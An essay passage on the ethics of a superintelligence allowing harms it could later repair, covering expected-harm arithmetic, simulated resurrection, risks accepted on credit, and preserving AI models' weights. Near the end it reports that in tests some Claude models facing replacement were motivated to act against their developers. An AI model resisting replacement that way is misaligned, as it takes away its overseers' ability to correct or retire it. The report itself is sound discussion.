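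Too much care could also make life feel empty. In Tegmark's *benevolent dictator* scenario, a superintelligence openly runs society for people's benefit. Many people find their lives pleasant but meaningless because they know that every challenge is artificial and that the machine has already made any discovery they might make.

These are good reasons for a machine to leave many things alone, but none of them applies to the cellar. Ruth's suffering was extreme, she hadn't agreed to it, and once the men had started hurting her, the machine wouldn't have had to rely on a prediction. A machine could let strangers meet without supervision and still open the door within seconds of her first scream. Horrors are a very small part of what people do, so preventing them would leave ordinary life mostly as it is. The machine wouldn't need to watch everyone if it could come when someone called. Babies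 and other people who can't call would need something to watch over them, which would take away some of their families' privacy.

The case for prevention also grows stronger as the machine becomes more capable, because much of the knowledge that lets it heal people would help it prevent harms easily and safely. But if it followed the expected-harm calculation, it would protect people less as it became better able to protect them. If repair became 99 percent likely and 99 percent complete, the expected remainder would fall from 28 to about 2, and a good worth 3 would be enough to justify letting the harm happen.

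People who build a superintelligence therefore have a reason not to let it permit horrors on the grounds that it can repair the harm later. A rule that put prevention first would also be easier to enforce, since outsiders could see whether the machine had intervened. They would find it much harder to check its estimate of how well a victim will be doing in ten years.

### Harms from before it had the power

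A new superintelligence would not have to justify permitting the harms that came before it, because it could not have stopped them. It might still have a duty to help the victims, as a doctor who moves to a town has duties to people who fell ill before she came. But healing them wouldn't absolve the people who could have protected them at the time.

As a superintelligence became more capable, there would be fewer harms it could excuse by saying it was not yet able to prevent them. If it becomes able to clear the innocent woman only after she has spent thirty years in prison, it isn't responsible for those years. But if it leaves her there another month because it is still working on a treatment that will make her young again, it has permitted that month.

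Most victims of past horrors are dead. Philosophy Bear asks why good simulators might create people who suffer, and discusses the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who thought that humanity should bring back everyone who had ever died. Historical records are incomplete, so someone who tried to do this by simulation might need a vast number of attempts to be sure of creating a close enough approximation of each person. Recreating a personality may also require running through its whole history, including the pain. Philosophy Bear offers this as a possible theodicy, in which we suffer now because someone is bringing us back this way.

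This would add new harms, which somebody chose to allow, to old ones that nobody can now prevent. To bring back one peasant who died of plague, the machine might have to give plague to thousands of simulated peasants, most of whom would turn out to be the wrong person. Turchin's original plan to rescue past sufferers by copying their worst moments had a similar problem. A defender could say that all the simulated peasants would have a good afterlife, but this repeats Owen's argument. The machine would also be in a worse position than Owen, who did not set up the torture himself, because it would have given the peasants plague.

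### Harms that people accept on credit

People may also tolerate harm now because they expect a future superintelligence to repair it. For example, a company might be careless with a toxic chemical because it thinks AI will soon cure any resulting diseases. Sparrow notes that a few people seem to think the benefits of AI justify its risks, and adds that the benefits would have to be substantial if the risks include human extinction.

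This is a weaker position than Owen's. He knew that he could heal Ruth and intended to do it himself, whereas the company is relying on a healer that doesn't exist yet. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone will build a superintelligence while the victims are still alive, a 70 percent chance that it will want to help them, and a 90 percent chance that it will be able to cure their disease. The chance of a repair is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50 percent. If the repair is again 80 percent complete, the expected remainder is

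100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 60.

The company would also impose this risk on people who had not agreed to it, and it would be in no position to promise the later cure.

Relying on later repair makes even less sense when the harm would come from the AI itself. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that a superintelligence could cause or help prevent severe suffering on an enormous scale. Suppose people rush to build one and accept a higher risk of losing control of it because they think a friendly superintelligence could make up for almost anything. If they do lose control, they won't have a friendly superintelligence to repair the harm. The chance of repair might be high on average, but it would be close to zero in the cases where the harm happened, so anyone weighing the risk should count the harm in full. Sotala and Gloor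 think that some work on making superintelligent AI safe would also reduce the risk of vast suffering, and that there may be further safeguards specifically against it.

Expecting a future repair is a much better reason for preserving something than for damaging it. If a patient has a disease that nobody can yet cure, it makes sense to avoid treatments that would rule out a later cure. Some people have applied similar reasoning to AI systems, which might be capable of suffering. In that case, people would be the powerful party and the machines the possible victims.

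Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have tentatively proposed keeping copies of the states of early AI systems so that these can "later receive benefits". They think this would let people handle immediate safety needs and fair compensation somewhat separately. The proposal resembles the case of the Minnesota shipowner who was right to stay at the dock in the storm but still had to pay for the damage. If safety requires people to restrict or test an AI system, that need justifies doing so, and later benefits would keep the system from bearing the whole burden. By the same reasoning, later benefits wouldn't justify treating it badly when safety didn't require it.

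*Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the proposal as a "type error" because it confuses what training selects for with what the system ends up valuing. Giving a system more of whatever its training rewarded might therefore not benefit it. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but few of us would accept extra grandchildren as compensation for an injury. To compensate a digital mind, people would first have to find out what is good for it.

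Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken some steps that would keep later redress possible. It has committed to preserving its models' *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training and needs in order to run, and to interviewing models about their own retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also expresses a hope of making past models publicly available again at some point. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that retiring models can create safety risks. In tests, some Claude models were motivated to act against their developers' intentions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions drawbacks for users, limits on research, and possible risks to the welfare of the models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the company's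 first model to go through the full retirement process.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights covers all models with significant use, including internal use, for the company's lifetime. He praised it as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, but thought much remained to be done, especially to preserve some form of access to older models.

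If models can be harmed, stored weights would allow only some kinds of repair. Someone could run the model again, and perhaps treat it better. But the weights don't record each conversation, so if the victim existed only during one conversation, saving the weights would not save it. A retirement interview could give the model a chance to object, which Owen never gave Ruth. If the model didn't object, that would be weak evidence that it had no complaint, because the company asking the questions also trained the model.
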